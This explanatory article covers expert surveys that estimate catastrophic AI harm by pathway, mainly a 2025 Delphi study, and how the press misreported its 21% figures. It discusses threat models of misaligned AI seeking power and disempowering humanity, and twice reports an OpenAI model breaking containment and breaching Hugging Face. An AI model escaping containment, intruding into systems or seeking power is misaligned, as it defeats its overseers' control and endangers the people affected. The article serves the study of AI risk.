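# Expert estimates of catastrophic AI harm by pathway: dangerous capabilities, cyberattacks and weapons development

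## The survey behind the 21 per cent figures

Some surveys ask people who study artificial intelligence (AI) for a single probability that it will cause harm on a very large scale within a stated period. Others ask for a separate probability for each pathway, meaning a described route from AI to catastrophe, such as people using AI to develop weapons. The best-known recent survey of the second kind comes from MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the University of Queensland. They asked 272 experts about 24 categories of AI risk in late 2025 and published the answers in June 2026. In two widely repeated results, the experts gave, on average, a 21.5% chance of catastrophe within five years from AI systems with dangerous capabilities and a 21.0% chance from weapons and cyberattacks.

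The experts in that study gave one answer for a category that combined weapons and cyberattacks, so the study has no separate figure for either, and none can be worked out from its data.

### Beliefs written as numbers

A subjective probability is a degree of belief expressed as a number. Someone who gives an event a 20% probability considers it as likely as drawing a red ball at random from an urn of 20 red balls and 80 white ones. Insurers pricing fire cover use frequencies instead, based on counts of past fires. Nobody has such a count for AI catastrophes. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the paper that reports the study, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) note that their figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies.

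A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as her stated probabilities imply, so about one in five of the events to which she gives 20% will occur. This can be checked over a few hundred weather forecasts, but not for the panel's 21%. Whether or not weapons and cyberattacks have produced a catastrophe when the five years end in September 2030, 21% could have been a sensible estimate in 2025. Saeri and colleagues also concede that their experts are specialists in AI risk, without a forecaster's record of accurate predictions.

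Elicitation is a structured procedure for getting such numbers from people. The structure is needed because experts can interpret a loose question in different ways. Asked how likely AI is to end in disaster, one might think of human extinction this century and another of a banking collapse before 2030. So the researchers specify the outcome, the horizon (the period within which the outcome must occur to count), what to assume about the world in the meantime and the form of the answer, and they choose a rule for combining the answers. Any of these choices can change the final number even if nobody's view of AI changes.

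The Delphi method is one such procedure. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described an experiment with it in 1963. Experts answer separately and anonymously. The organisers then show everyone how the group answered and the reasons people gave, and each expert may revise their answers. Anonymity makes experts less likely to defer to famous colleagues or the majority, and sharing reasons helps identify disagreements that arose only because people read a definition differently. Burnham's article for MIT's business school, *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, fairly accurately describes the aim as clarifying where experts agree and disagree.

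A Delphi study can't correct a mistake that the whole panel shares, and it need not end in consensus. In this one, Saeri and colleagues report that disagreement over severity was greatest at the extremes, where experts "diverge sharply" on how much probability to give to catastrophe. They list dangerous capabilities among the categories with more disagreement, because there is no historical record to start from. The 21% figures are averages across that disagreement and should not be read as numbers the panel agreed on.

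Asking about each pathway separately helps in deciding which risks to address first. Earlier surveys had mostly treated AI as one risk. Forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Saeri and colleagues cite, put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%, but a regulator who accepts that figure still doesn't know whether to spend her budget on malware, laboratories or market concentration. ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, advises organisations to rank risks by likelihood and impact and allocate effort accordingly, which requires a figure for each risk. The evidence also differs between pathways, because experts can start from a record of past cybercrime but have no comparable record for misaligned AI systems, whose goals conflict with those of their designers or users. Separate figures do require somebody to decide where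 one pathway ends and the next begins.

### Twenty-four risks, three rounds

Saeri and colleagues took their 24 categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of 1,725 risks gathered from 74 earlier frameworks. The categories range from toxic content and loss of privacy to competition between AI developers and the welfare of AI systems. The 272 experts came from universities, companies, governments and civil society in 37 countries, and 214 of them (79%) completed all three rounds. Experts rated severity only for the categories they said they knew about, so each figure is based on ratings from fewer than 272 people. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the work and reviewed the design but, according to the paper, had no influence on the collection, analysis or reporting of the data.

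The first round, in September 2025, collected ratings and optional written reasons. In October the experts saw the group's answers and the anonymised reasons, and could change their own ratings. They could change them again in November. The form carried over each person's earlier answers, so an expert who changed nothing kept the old rating.

For each category an expert had 100 points to spread over five levels of severity: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. The points work as percentages. Suppose an expert gives the five levels 5, 15, 30, 30 and 20 points. Her chance of a catastrophic outcome is 20%. With the levels numbered 1 to 5, her expected severity is

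1 × 0.05 + 2 × 0.15 + 3 × 0.30 + 4 × 0.30 + 5 × 0.20 = 3.45.

A colleague who puts 55 points on "substantial" and 45 on "severe" also has an average score of 3.45, but sees no chance of catastrophe. The published results include both average scores and probabilities of catastrophe, and some of the confusion in the press comes from mixing them up.

The experts did this twice, once for each of two scenarios. Under business as usual, organisations and governments continue their existing practices and introduce no additional AI-specific mitigations. Under pragmatic mitigations, they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The researchers deliberately kept that description short because a precise figure, such as a share of GDP, might have biased the answers towards it. They accept that different experts may therefore have imagined quite different policies.

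### The results

These are the five categories that Saeri and colleagues present as the most severe, under business as usual, for late 2025 to late 2030:

| Risk category | Mean probability of a catastrophic outcome | 95% interval | Mean severity (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9 to 26.4 | 3.49 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1 to 27.5 | 3.49 |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 12.1 to 24.8 | 3.47 |
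| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0 to 21.6 | 3.49 |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9 to 18.1 | 3.44 |

The intervals come from bootstrapping, in which researchers draw new panels at random from the answers they already have, recompute the average each time and see how much it varies. They indicate how much the average might have differed with another set of similar experts, but not whether such experts tend to estimate too high or too low. The top two categories are half a percentage point apart, and their intervals are 9.5 and 12.4 points wide, so the order of the two is not informative.

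The five categories were selected by mean severity. Competitive dynamics (an AI "race" that leads developers to release unsafe systems) therefore ties with the top two despite a clearly lower chance of catastrophe, and false information is included at 12.8%. The list omits AI misalignment, although its chance of catastrophe was about 17% (Saeri and colleagues give 9% under pragmatic mitigations, after a fall of 8 points), and governance failure, at about 14%. In the full study, 18 of the 24 categories reached at least 10%. The researchers describe 10% as a reference level for comparing answers and warn that small changes to the severity scale could move individual categories across it.

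With pragmatic mitigations, the estimate for dangerous capabilities falls to 12%, as does the estimate for weapons and cyberattacks. In that scenario, environmental harm is also at 12%, power centralization is at 11%, as is inequality and unemployment, and competitive dynamics drops to 7%. A fall of nine or ten points might mean that experts think the two leading risks are tractable, or only that higher figures have further to fall. Saeri and colleagues say their design cannot separate these explanations.

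### From the paper to the headlines

The experts who rated the category gave, on average, a 21.0% chance that the use of AI for weapons or cyberattacks will cause harm at the top level of the study's severity scale by September 2030, assuming no additional AI-specific mitigations. Harm reaches that level if it involves more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion US dollars in financial losses, or intangible damage on a civilisational scale, such as a global collapse of democracy. Few news reports have room for all these details, and leaving some out changes what readers learn.

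Omitting the financial threshold distorts the survey's result the most. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe*, published on 27 July 2026, opens with a "one-in-five chance" that AI will acquire dangerous weapons capabilities or do harm on a scale that "could kill millions", and mentions the financial threshold only further down. International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) gives the 100 billion dollar threshold in a line under the headline, but its first sentence mentions only harm to humanity and a million deaths. Readers who rely on those opening sentences will think that experts see a one-in-five chance of mass death. The experts answered a much wider question. An expert who expected AI-assisted cyberattacks to cost 150 billion dollars and kill nobody should have counted that outcome as "catastrophic". Since each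 expert gave one distribution per category for all kinds of harm together, the study has no separate figure for deaths. If the experts were consistent, the probability they would give to mass death on this pathway can't be higher than 21%, and it may be far lower.

The same Axios sentence is unclear about what the 21.5% measures. It is the probability of a catastrophe resulting from dangerous capabilities, not the probability that AI systems will have those capabilities. An expert could be certain that AI systems will have dangerous capabilities, or already have them, and still put the probability of catastrophe at 5%. One panellist wrote that AI-enhanced drones in the war in Ukraine had already done "severe" harm in this category.

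A smaller change in wording started close to the study. Burnham defines catastrophic outcomes as harms that include "the potential for" more than a million deaths, whereas the study's scale counts only deaths that happen. An AI-designed pathogen that could kill a million people, but that police seized before anyone released it, would therefore meet Burnham's definition but not the study's. Burnham's looser definition covers more events, which makes 21% a less alarming figure. International Business Times then quoted the "potential for" phrase as the study's own definition. The research team's public summary, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, uses "could include" instead. Readers will most likely understand this correctly, as meaning that deaths are one of several ways to reach the threshold, but a hurried reader could think that potential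 deaths are enough.

Some reports turn the separate figures into one. *AI, 5년 내 수백만명 사망·수백조원 손실 초래 가능성*, in the Korean daily Segye Ilbo, keeps all three parts of the threshold but gives a single chance of AI catastrophe averaging more than 20%. In the University of Queensland's press release, *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), the study's co-author Michael Noetel puts the chance of catastrophic outcomes "from AI" at 10% or more. Both statements could be correct as lower limits, because a catastrophe by any one pathway is a catastrophe from AI. But readers will take them for the panel's estimate of the total risk, and no such estimate exists. Saeri and colleagues point out that they never asked for the probability that at least one catastrophe occurs, and MIT Sloan's press release, *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), warns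 against combining the per-risk figures.

The International Business Times headline, "One In Five Think It Could Develop Dangerous Capabilities", has a different fault. It presents an average probability as a share of experts. If every expert had answered 21.5%, the average would be the same, but all of them would think catastrophe possible. The study happens to contain a share of almost the same size. In a question that didn't ask for probabilities, all the experts also chose up to three risks that worried them most, and 21.6% of them picked dangerous capabilities (26.8% picked weapons and cyberattacks).

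Axios also wrongly writes that the five listed risks "stood out with higher probabilities" than the rest of the 18. Misalignment and governance failure both have higher probabilities than false information. Axios adds that the chances stayed above 10% with mitigations. Five risks did stay above 10%, but they include environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment, instead of competitive dynamics and false information.

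The press releases also misdescribe the business-as-usual scenario. The University of Queensland release describes it as "if no action is taken", and the MIT Sloan release as current trajectories "without mitigation". The experts assessed a milder scenario, in which existing safeguards and practices continue and nobody adds to them. Both releases quote Neil Thompson, the director of MIT FutureTech, as saying that nuclear power or aviation would treat risks at this level as intolerable. His comparison works only if the panel's percentages can represent real-world rates, and a note in the paper he co-wrote says they are not calibrated as such.

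A post by the research team on an online forum, *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, accurately summarises the scenario, the three-part threshold and the per-risk wording in one sentence. *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, in the trade publication IDM, includes all three criteria and explains the Delphi method correctly. Its one error is to say that the experts defined catastrophe; the researchers wrote the scale, and the experts used it to answer. NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030* includes the 100 billion dollars but shortens a million deaths to "mass casualties" and omits the intangible harms.

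Axios reported the figures alongside that month's news that an OpenAI model had broken containment and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The experts had given their last answers eight months earlier, in November 2025, so the breach could not have influenced their estimates.

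## How surveys divide AI catastrophe into pathways

The Delphi panel gave each category its own probability of catastrophe. Other researchers have asked what share of AI catastrophes each pathway would account for, how many people AI might kill compared with pathogens or nuclear weapons, how likely each step towards a disaster is, or how worried people are. These questions all produce percentages that look alike in a news report but measure different things, so a calculation that works with one kind of percentage can be meaningless with another.

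### A separate probability for every category

Each expert in the Delphi study had a separate 100 points for every category she rated, so her "catastrophic" points did not have to add up to a fixed total across categories. Several catastrophes could happen in the same five years, and one could belong to several categories. Saeri and colleagues give the example of an AI system that helps someone synthesise a bioweapon, which plausibly belongs under dangerous capabilities as well as under weapons and cyberattacks.

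The panel's average estimates for misalignment, governance failure and the five top-ranked risks add up to about 121%, without counting the other 17 categories. This sum is the expected number of these seven categories in which a catastrophic outcome occurs, about 1.2, not the probability of a catastrophe. A catastrophe that belongs to two categories counts twice.

Finding the chance of at least one catastrophe requires a further number. For two categories, A and B, the rule is

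P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

The study has estimates for the probability of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities (21.5%) and from weapons and cyberattacks (21.0%), but it has no estimate for the probability of both. The probability of at least one would be 21.5% if every catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks were also one from dangerous capabilities, 38% if the two were independent, and 42.5% if they never occurred together. Saeri and colleagues think catastrophic outcomes are likely to be correlated, and if that means they tend to occur together, the probability is below 38%.

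Even this range is calculated as if both averages came from the same people. Experts skipped the categories they didn't know, so the number of raters per category varied from 34 to 163. An expert who rated only one of the two categories has no recorded view on how much the two overlap.

These are small drawbacks for a reader interested in one pathway. A ministry responsible for weapons control can use the 21.0% without knowing anything about the other 23 categories, and can compare the category's figures under the two scenarios.

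### Shares of a catastrophe that has already happened

Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett started from the other end. In a survey that they ran in August 2020 and published in 2021, they told respondents to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, as extinction would. They then asked how likely it was that each of five scenarios had been the cause:

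- **Superintelligence.** A single AI system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes capable of taking over the world.
- **Influence-seeking.** Developers accidentally train many AI systems to seek influence. Once these systems are capable enough they fail catastrophically, and humans die out or permanently lose all influence over the future.
- **Easy-to-measure goals.** AI systems pursue what is easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence.
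- **War.** Developments in AI worsen a war between humans, who bring about the catastrophe with AI-enabled, nuclear or other weapons.
- **Misuse.** One or more people or organisations deliberately misuse AI, outside such a war.

A sixth option covered all other scenarios. The definitions excluded some cases to prevent double counting. Misuse, for example, left out any war that would not have happened without AI. A complete set of answers should therefore add up to 100%.

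The survey went to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Their median answers for the five named scenarios all fell between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. These six medians add up to between 70% and 82.5%, since medians need not add up to 100% even when each person's answers do. The median estimate for the three scenarios about misaligned AI combined was 50%, although their separate medians add up to 37.5% at most.

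The median estimates for the five scenarios were similar, but hardly any of the researchers thought the scenarios about equally likely. The medians were close because they combined the answers of people who disagreed about which scenario was the main danger. Nearly two thirds of respondents (64%) gave 10% or less to at least three of the scenarios, and every scenario received an estimate of 70% or more from at least one respondent. For superintelligence, a quarter of the answers were at or below 5% and another quarter were at or above 20%. Respondents also weren't confident in their estimates. Their median confidence rating was 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds of a fair die).

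Some of the disagreement was related to respondents' jobs. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a blog post about the survey's unpublished full results, reports that people in government and policy work leaned slightly towards war and misuse, while technical researchers leaned slightly towards problems with what AI systems optimise for. The blogger estimated the difference from the graphs as roughly 15% versus 10%.

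Shares contain no information about the size of the risk. A researcher who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% and a colleague who puts it at 50% can agree on every share. To turn a share into an ordinary probability, one has to multiply it by the probability of the assumed catastrophe:

P(catastrophe from misuse) = P(AI catastrophe) × P(misuse, given an AI catastrophe).

The researchers also asked for that overall probability. According to Astral Codex Ten, the median was about 10%, and individual answers ranged from 0.1% to 100%. Multiplying 10% by the median share for misuse gives roughly 1%, and the same calculation for war also gives roughly 1%. Both results are rough because the product of two medians need not be the median of the products. For example, if the people who worried most about misuse were also the most pessimistic overall, the average probability of a misuse catastrophe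 would be higher than the product of the average share and the average risk. It would be more accurate to multiply each person's answers together before taking an average.

### Separate causes of death

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament divided catastrophic risk by cause, asking participants to estimate the chances of disasters from AI, biological threats (including engineered pathogens) and nuclear weapons. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, it ran from June to October 2022 and brought together specialists in these risks and superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity, about 800 million people, within five years, and asked about extinction separately.

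Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)* reports that the tournament had 169 participants, whose median estimate of the chance of extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 3% among experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 was 0.8% from engineered pathogens and 1.8% from all biological causes. The tournament announcement, as copied by Longterm Wiki, lists the median expert estimates for all causes combined as a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100.

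The participants worked in teams and could win money for accurate answers. The tournament was meant to combine the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill into a shared estimate, but Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that the two groups did not converge. Their estimates of the risk of extinction from AI differ by a factor of nearly eight.

A 3% median for AI and a 6% median for all causes do not imply that experts attribute half of the extinction risk to AI. The expert who gave the median answer to one question may not have given the median answer to the other, so the ratio may not match anyone's opinion. Readers can check whether one expert's answers are consistent, because her total must be at least as high as her highest figure for a single cause and no higher than the sum of her figures for all causes.

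Counting deaths makes it easier to say afterwards whether a forecast came true. It also excludes purely financial disasters, which the Delphi study counts.

Some disasters have two causes, so a question about causes of death needs a rule for counting them. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to a pandemic from a pathogen that terrorists designed with AI, 2% to all other AI disasters, and 0.5% to engineered pandemics without AI, and assumes that only one of these can happen. Her total is 3.5%. If a disaster counts under every cause that contributed to it, she should answer 3% for AI and 1.5% for pathogens, but adding those figures gives 4.5% because the AI-designed pandemic is counted twice. If only the immediate cause counts, she should answer 2% for AI and 1.5% for pathogens, which add up to the correct total. The second rule lowers her AI figure by a third, even though her beliefs about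 AI are the same, because it counts the AI-designed pandemic only as a pathogen risk.

### Chains of conditional steps

A forecaster can also divide a single pathway into steps. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, did this for the possibility that AI systems whose goals conflict with ours take power from humanity by 2070. Carlsmith, who was then working at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated a conditional probability for each step, which is the chance that the step happens if all the earlier ones have. The estimates are his own rather than a panel's.

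| Step, by 2070 | Probability, given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It is possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that plan and understand how power works | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that would | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and together do more than a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
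| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The final product is his estimate of about 5%. In May 2022 he raised his overall figure to more than 10%.

The 65% in the fourth row is his probability that power-seeking AI will do a trillion dollars of damage, given that the first three steps have already happened. His overall probability of that damage is 13.5%, shown in the last column. A trillion dollars is ten times the financial threshold in the Delphi study. The headline figure from this chain is 13.5% if "catastrophe" means damage on that scale, or 5% if it means the end of human control.

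Carlsmith's 5% estimate leaves out scenarios in which AI gives people dangerous power, so it excludes most of what the Delphi study calls weapons and cyberattacks. Analysts have built step-by-step models like his for biological and cyber attacks.

A common objection to long chains is that they make the final estimate too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, called this the "multiple stage fallacy". By the fifth step, a forecaster has to imagine a world in which companies have released misaligned systems that have done enormous damage. Such a world may be quite likely to fail again, but if she answers with today's world in mind, her figure will be too low. People also hesitate to call anything nearly certain. Someone who never goes above 90% will get at most 35% from ten steps and 12% from twenty, even if every step is practically guaranteed. The chain also misses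 any catastrophe that happens by a route that skips one of the steps.

Carlsmith accepts that all three problems are real, and he treats the product of his probabilities as a lower bound because of the last one. He would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking disasters that do not fit his steps. But he points out that a short argument, or a direct guess at the conclusion, can hide how many separate events must happen. Some outcomes do depend on many conditions. Showing that multiplying probabilities is biased also doesn't show that guessing the conclusion directly is less biased.

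He also tried a version with three steps: such systems become feasible (65%), safe ones are much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones (35%), and the unsafe ones disempower humanity catastrophically (20%). These multiply to 4.6%, slightly below his six-step result. If the number of steps had been lowering his estimate, the shorter version should have given a higher result. The two results are slightly inconsistent, because any future that satisfies the six steps also satisfies the three, so the three-step probability can't be lower. The half-point difference is well within the uncertainty he admits to.

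This is only weak evidence against the objection. Carlsmith says the exercise probably removes little bias, since he was used to thinking in six steps and had tried to keep his answers consistent. Giving the long chain to one group and the short chain to another would be a much better test.

The bigger problem may be that small changes to the steps can change the product a lot. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five steps raises the result from 5% to 12%. Carlsmith's own low and high figures for the steps gave results from about 1% to about 40%. A chain of steps is more useful for showing where two people disagree. If one says 5% and the other 30%, they can compare their figures for each step and may find that nearly all of the difference comes from the third step.

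### Ratings of concern

Some surveys list scenarios without asking for probabilities. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, did this as part of a large survey in October 2023, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The group looked for everyone who had published in 2022 at one of six leading AI venues (five conferences and a journal) and found working email addresses for 18,459 people. Of these, 2,778 (15%) responded, most of them for $50 or an equivalent gift to charity.

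This group is much broader than the Delphi panel. Its members build or study AI systems and need not know anything about AI risk. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, to avoid attracting people because they were worried. In *FAQ*, an article about the survey's methods, Grace argues that few respondents could have come from the AI safety community, because only 10.3% said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of machines smarter than humans. The researchers also compared samples of respondents and non-respondents. People working in industry were 61% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and people with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely. Both groups are therefore underrepresented in the results.

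To keep the survey short, the researchers assigned most questions at random to some of the respondents. A group of 1,345 rated how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserves over the next thirty years. These five had the largest shares answering "substantial" or "extreme":

| Scenario | Share choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern |
|---|---|
| AI spreads false information, such as deepfakes | 86% |
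| AI manipulates large-scale public opinion | 79% |
| AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations | 73% |
| AI worsens economic inequality | 71% |

The third row is the closest match to the Delphi study's weapons and cyberattacks. Its 73% is a share of respondents and doesn't measure probability, because a respondent could choose "extreme" for something likely and bad or for something unlikely and horrifying. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their results cannot separate the two, though their separate questions on human extinction did ask for probabilities. The table therefore doesn't show that AI researchers expect false information to do more damage than engineered viruses, since many of them may simply have thought that deepfakes are certain to spread.

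Experts' concern about a risk also can't be reliably converted into an estimate of its severity. The Delphi study measured both, and overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the experts' top concerns but only twentieth by expected severity. Part of that difference may come from who answered, since fewer experts rated severity than named their concerns.

An advantage of ratings is that most people can say whether something worries them, while few have a considered view on whether a catastrophe has a 2% or a 6% chance. Asking for a probability anyway can produce numbers they would not defend. Ratings can show which dangers researchers want somebody to work on, but not how much risk remains.

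### One expert, three formats

An invented expert shows how much the format matters. She considers the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next five years, using one fixed definition of catastrophe. To keep the arithmetic simple, she assumes that at most one will happen, and she believes the following:

- There is a 6% chance that people cause it deliberately with an AI system that has dangerous capabilities.
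- There is a 2% chance that people cause it deliberately with more ordinary AI, for instance in conventional weapons.
- There is a 2% chance that an AI system with dangerous capabilities causes it without anybody intending the harm.
- There is a 2% chance that it happens in some other way.

Her overall probability is 12%. Three survey teams, none of which asks for that total, then contact her.

| Format | Question | Answer |
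|---|---|---|
| Separate probabilities | How likely is a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks, and how likely is one from dangerous capabilities? | 8% and 8% |
| Shares | If AI has caused a catastrophe, how likely is it that people did so deliberately? | 67% |
| Chain | How likely is each step towards a deliberate catastrophe with a highly capable AI system? | 80% × 50% × 50% × 30% = 6% |

In the first format, the 6% for deliberate use of a highly capable system counts in both categories. Each category also includes 2% from a route that the other leaves out, so both total 8%. Adding them gives 16%, which is more than her probability of any AI catastrophe. The 67% in the second format is 8 divided by 12. The chain multiplies the probabilities that a sufficiently capable system exists, that someone with harmful intentions gets access to it, that they attempt an attack and that the attack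 is catastrophic. The product is 6% rather than 8% because the chain leaves out deliberate attacks with less capable AI.

A newspaper could accurately report that she sees an 8% risk from weapons and cyberattacks, that she expects people to be behind two thirds of AI catastrophes, or that she puts the chance of a catastrophic attack with highly capable AI at 6%. If she later halved all four of her original probabilities, the 8% would fall to 4% and the 6% to 3%, but the two-thirds share would not change.

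## Where dangerous capabilities end and cyberattacks and weapons begin

The invented expert gave 8% to each of two categories because she counted most of the same attacks in both. The Delphi panel's estimates of 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks could overlap just as much, or hardly at all, depending on which catastrophes the experts had in mind when they rated each category. The study's definitions left much of that choice to the experts.

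### The definitions and the rule

Before rating a category, the experts saw its name and a short description. Dangerous capabilities, number 7.2 in the taxonomy, covers AI systems that develop, gain access to or receive capabilities that raise their potential to cause mass harm. The description lists eight such capabilities, two of which, cyber-offence and the development or acquisition of weapons, are also covered by the cyberattacks and weapons category. The other six are deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, AI development, situational awareness (a system's grasp of its own circumstances, such as whether someone is testing it) and self-proliferation (spreading copies of itself). According to the description, malicious people, misaligned AI systems or a failure in the system may cause the harm.

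Weapons and cyberattacks, number 4.2, covers people who use AI for any of three purposes:

- to develop cyber weapons, for example by writing malware that is cheaper and more effective;
- to develop new weapons or improve existing ones, including lethal autonomous weapons, high-yield explosives, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons;
- to cause mass harm with weapons.

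In a footnote to their results, Saeri and colleagues give a rule for telling the two categories apart. A harm belongs to weapons and cyberattacks if it requires a person to wield AI as a weapon, and to dangerous capabilities if it could come about through misuse, misalignment or accident alike. They mention showing the experts the descriptions, but don't mention showing them this rule, so the experts may have had to decide for themselves how to separate the categories.

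The rule would not have settled every case, because its answer depends on how broadly one describes an event. Suppose terrorists use AI to design a virus, then release it and start a pandemic. A terrorist attack requires people with a weapon, so under that description the event belongs to weapons and cyberattacks. It is also accurate to call the event a pandemic from an AI-designed virus, and because a laboratory accident or a misaligned system could also cause one, that description places it under dangerous capabilities.

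The study's public summaries describe the two categories somewhat differently. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's web page shortens the description of dangerous capabilities, dropping the sentence about malicious people, misaligned systems and failures. The description no longer shows that misuse counts, although the page mentions the misuse of dangerous capabilities elsewhere. The page also changes the end of the description of cyberattacks and weapons to "or otherwise cause mass harm", which no longer requires a weapon. MIT Sloan gives self-improvement, autonomy and persuasion as examples of advanced capabilities, but leaves out cyber-offence and weapons development, the two capabilities where the categories overlap.

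### A capability and an act

The two categories would overlap even if they were drafted carefully, because one catastrophe can easily involve both. The dangerous capabilities category covers features of an AI system that make a catastrophe possible, while the weapons and cyberattacks category covers things that people do.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) divides such a catastrophe into a hazard (a potential source of harm), an event and a consequence. For CBRN risks, the hazard is an AI model with CBRN capabilities, the event is the release of a CBRN agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Chin, who is also one of the Delphi paper's many co-authors, treats the capability as only a potential source of harm because it has peaceful uses too, as when a model that knows a great deal of biology helps with medical research.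 In these terms, an expert rating dangerous capabilities is considering catastrophes that start from a certain hazard, while an expert rating weapons and cyberattacks is considering those that include a certain kind of event.

Chin also classifies each risk along several dimensions at once, including whether anyone intends the harm and whether it comes from a model succeeding or failing at something. Chin classifies CBRN risk as intentional and as coming from a model that succeeds. A harm can be both deliberate and the result of a highly capable model, but the Delphi taxonomy lists these as two separate items on a single list.

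A road-safety survey would have the same problem if it asked for the chance of a fatal crash involving a car that can exceed 200 kilometres an hour, and then for the chance of one involving a drunk driver. A fatal crash involving a drunk driver in a sports car would count towards both. One involving a sober driver in a sports car would count only towards the first, and one involving a drunk driver in an old van only towards the second.

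Enabling conditions are also harder to count than acts. Suppose a group that already knows how to make a nerve agent uses a chatbot to save itself a week of reading. Its attack fits the description of weapons and cyberattacks, because the group used AI to develop a weapon. Whether the attack also resulted from a dangerous capability depends on how much the chatbot raised the potential for mass harm, and the study sets no minimum. One expert might count every attack in which AI played some part, while another might count only those that would have been impossible without it.

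### "Mutually exclusive"

In the supplement to their paper, Saeri and colleagues write that the taxonomy was designed to be mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive, meaning that every risk should fit in exactly one category. They say this was important because the experts needed to rate clearly distinct risks. But in the footnote with the rule, they write that these two categories "overlap in practice", and that Peter Slattery and colleagues, who built the taxonomy, had put each risk in its single most relevant category "rather than treating them as mutually exclusive".

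These statements contradict each other if they are about the same thing. The most charitable interpretation is that the supplement describes how Slattery and colleagues filed the risks in the MIT repository. They gave each risk one place, but a risk could still involve more than one subject, just as a book about the economics of war has one shelf number but is about both economics and war.

Assigning each item to a single category works for a database but not for probabilities. An expert who estimates the chance of a catastrophe "from dangerous capabilities" has to consider every catastrophe that fits that description, including those that fit another category better, since the experts had no instructions to exclude them. The footnote is therefore the better guide to the 21% figures. Saeri and colleagues similarly note among the study's limitations that some risks overlap or interact, but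 the taxonomy "forced distinct labels".

### Four cases

Applying the rule to particular events shows where it works and where it doesn't.

| Case | Category under the rule | Other categories that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorists make a bioweapon with AI's help | Weapons and cyberattacks | Dangerous capabilities |
| Criminals write malware with AI | Weapons and cyberattacks | Dangerous capabilities, if the AI is capable enough; fraud and scams |
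| An army uses AI-guided drones | Weapons and cyberattacks | Dangerous capabilities, on a broad interpretation |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Dangerous capabilities | AI misalignment |

The researchers' own example of overlap is an AI-assisted bioweapon. Terrorists have to make and release the weapon, so the rule points to weapons and cyberattacks. But the description of dangerous capabilities includes weapons development and malicious people, so a reader who didn't know the rule would have no reason to exclude the attack from that category. The ambiguity disappears in a scenario one panellist imagined, where an AI system running laboratory experiments to solve some human problem creates a harmful virus and lets it leak. Nobody uses the virus as a weapon, so the scenario can't belong to weapons and cyberattacks, even though the virus and the number of deaths might be the same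 as in the terrorist attack.

**Criminal malware.** This is the easiest of the four cases because the description of weapons and cyberattacks explicitly mentions malware. Whether it also involves dangerous capabilities depends on the AI system. An assistant that tidies up a criminal's code hardly adds to anyone's potential for mass harm, but a system that finds unknown flaws in banking software and exploits them without help obviously does. Malware also borders on a third category, fraud and scams, which includes blackmail, because criminals often use malware to extort money.

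**Military drones.** The description of weapons and cyberattacks also includes lethal autonomous weapons. The taxonomy groups this category under "malicious actors & misuse", but an army's drones count even if the army isn't malicious and breaks no law. Saeri and colleagues write of people "using or misusing" AI as a tool, and note that the category runs from national programmes for autonomous weapons to lone individuals with off-the-shelf software. It is less clear why drones would belong to dangerous capabilities. Steering and recognising targets aren't among the eight capabilities listed, and "weapons development" more naturally means that an AI system helps design a weapon than that somebody installs it in one. A drone that attacks the wrong people because its software fails fits more easily, since dangerous capabilities does include accidents and failures.

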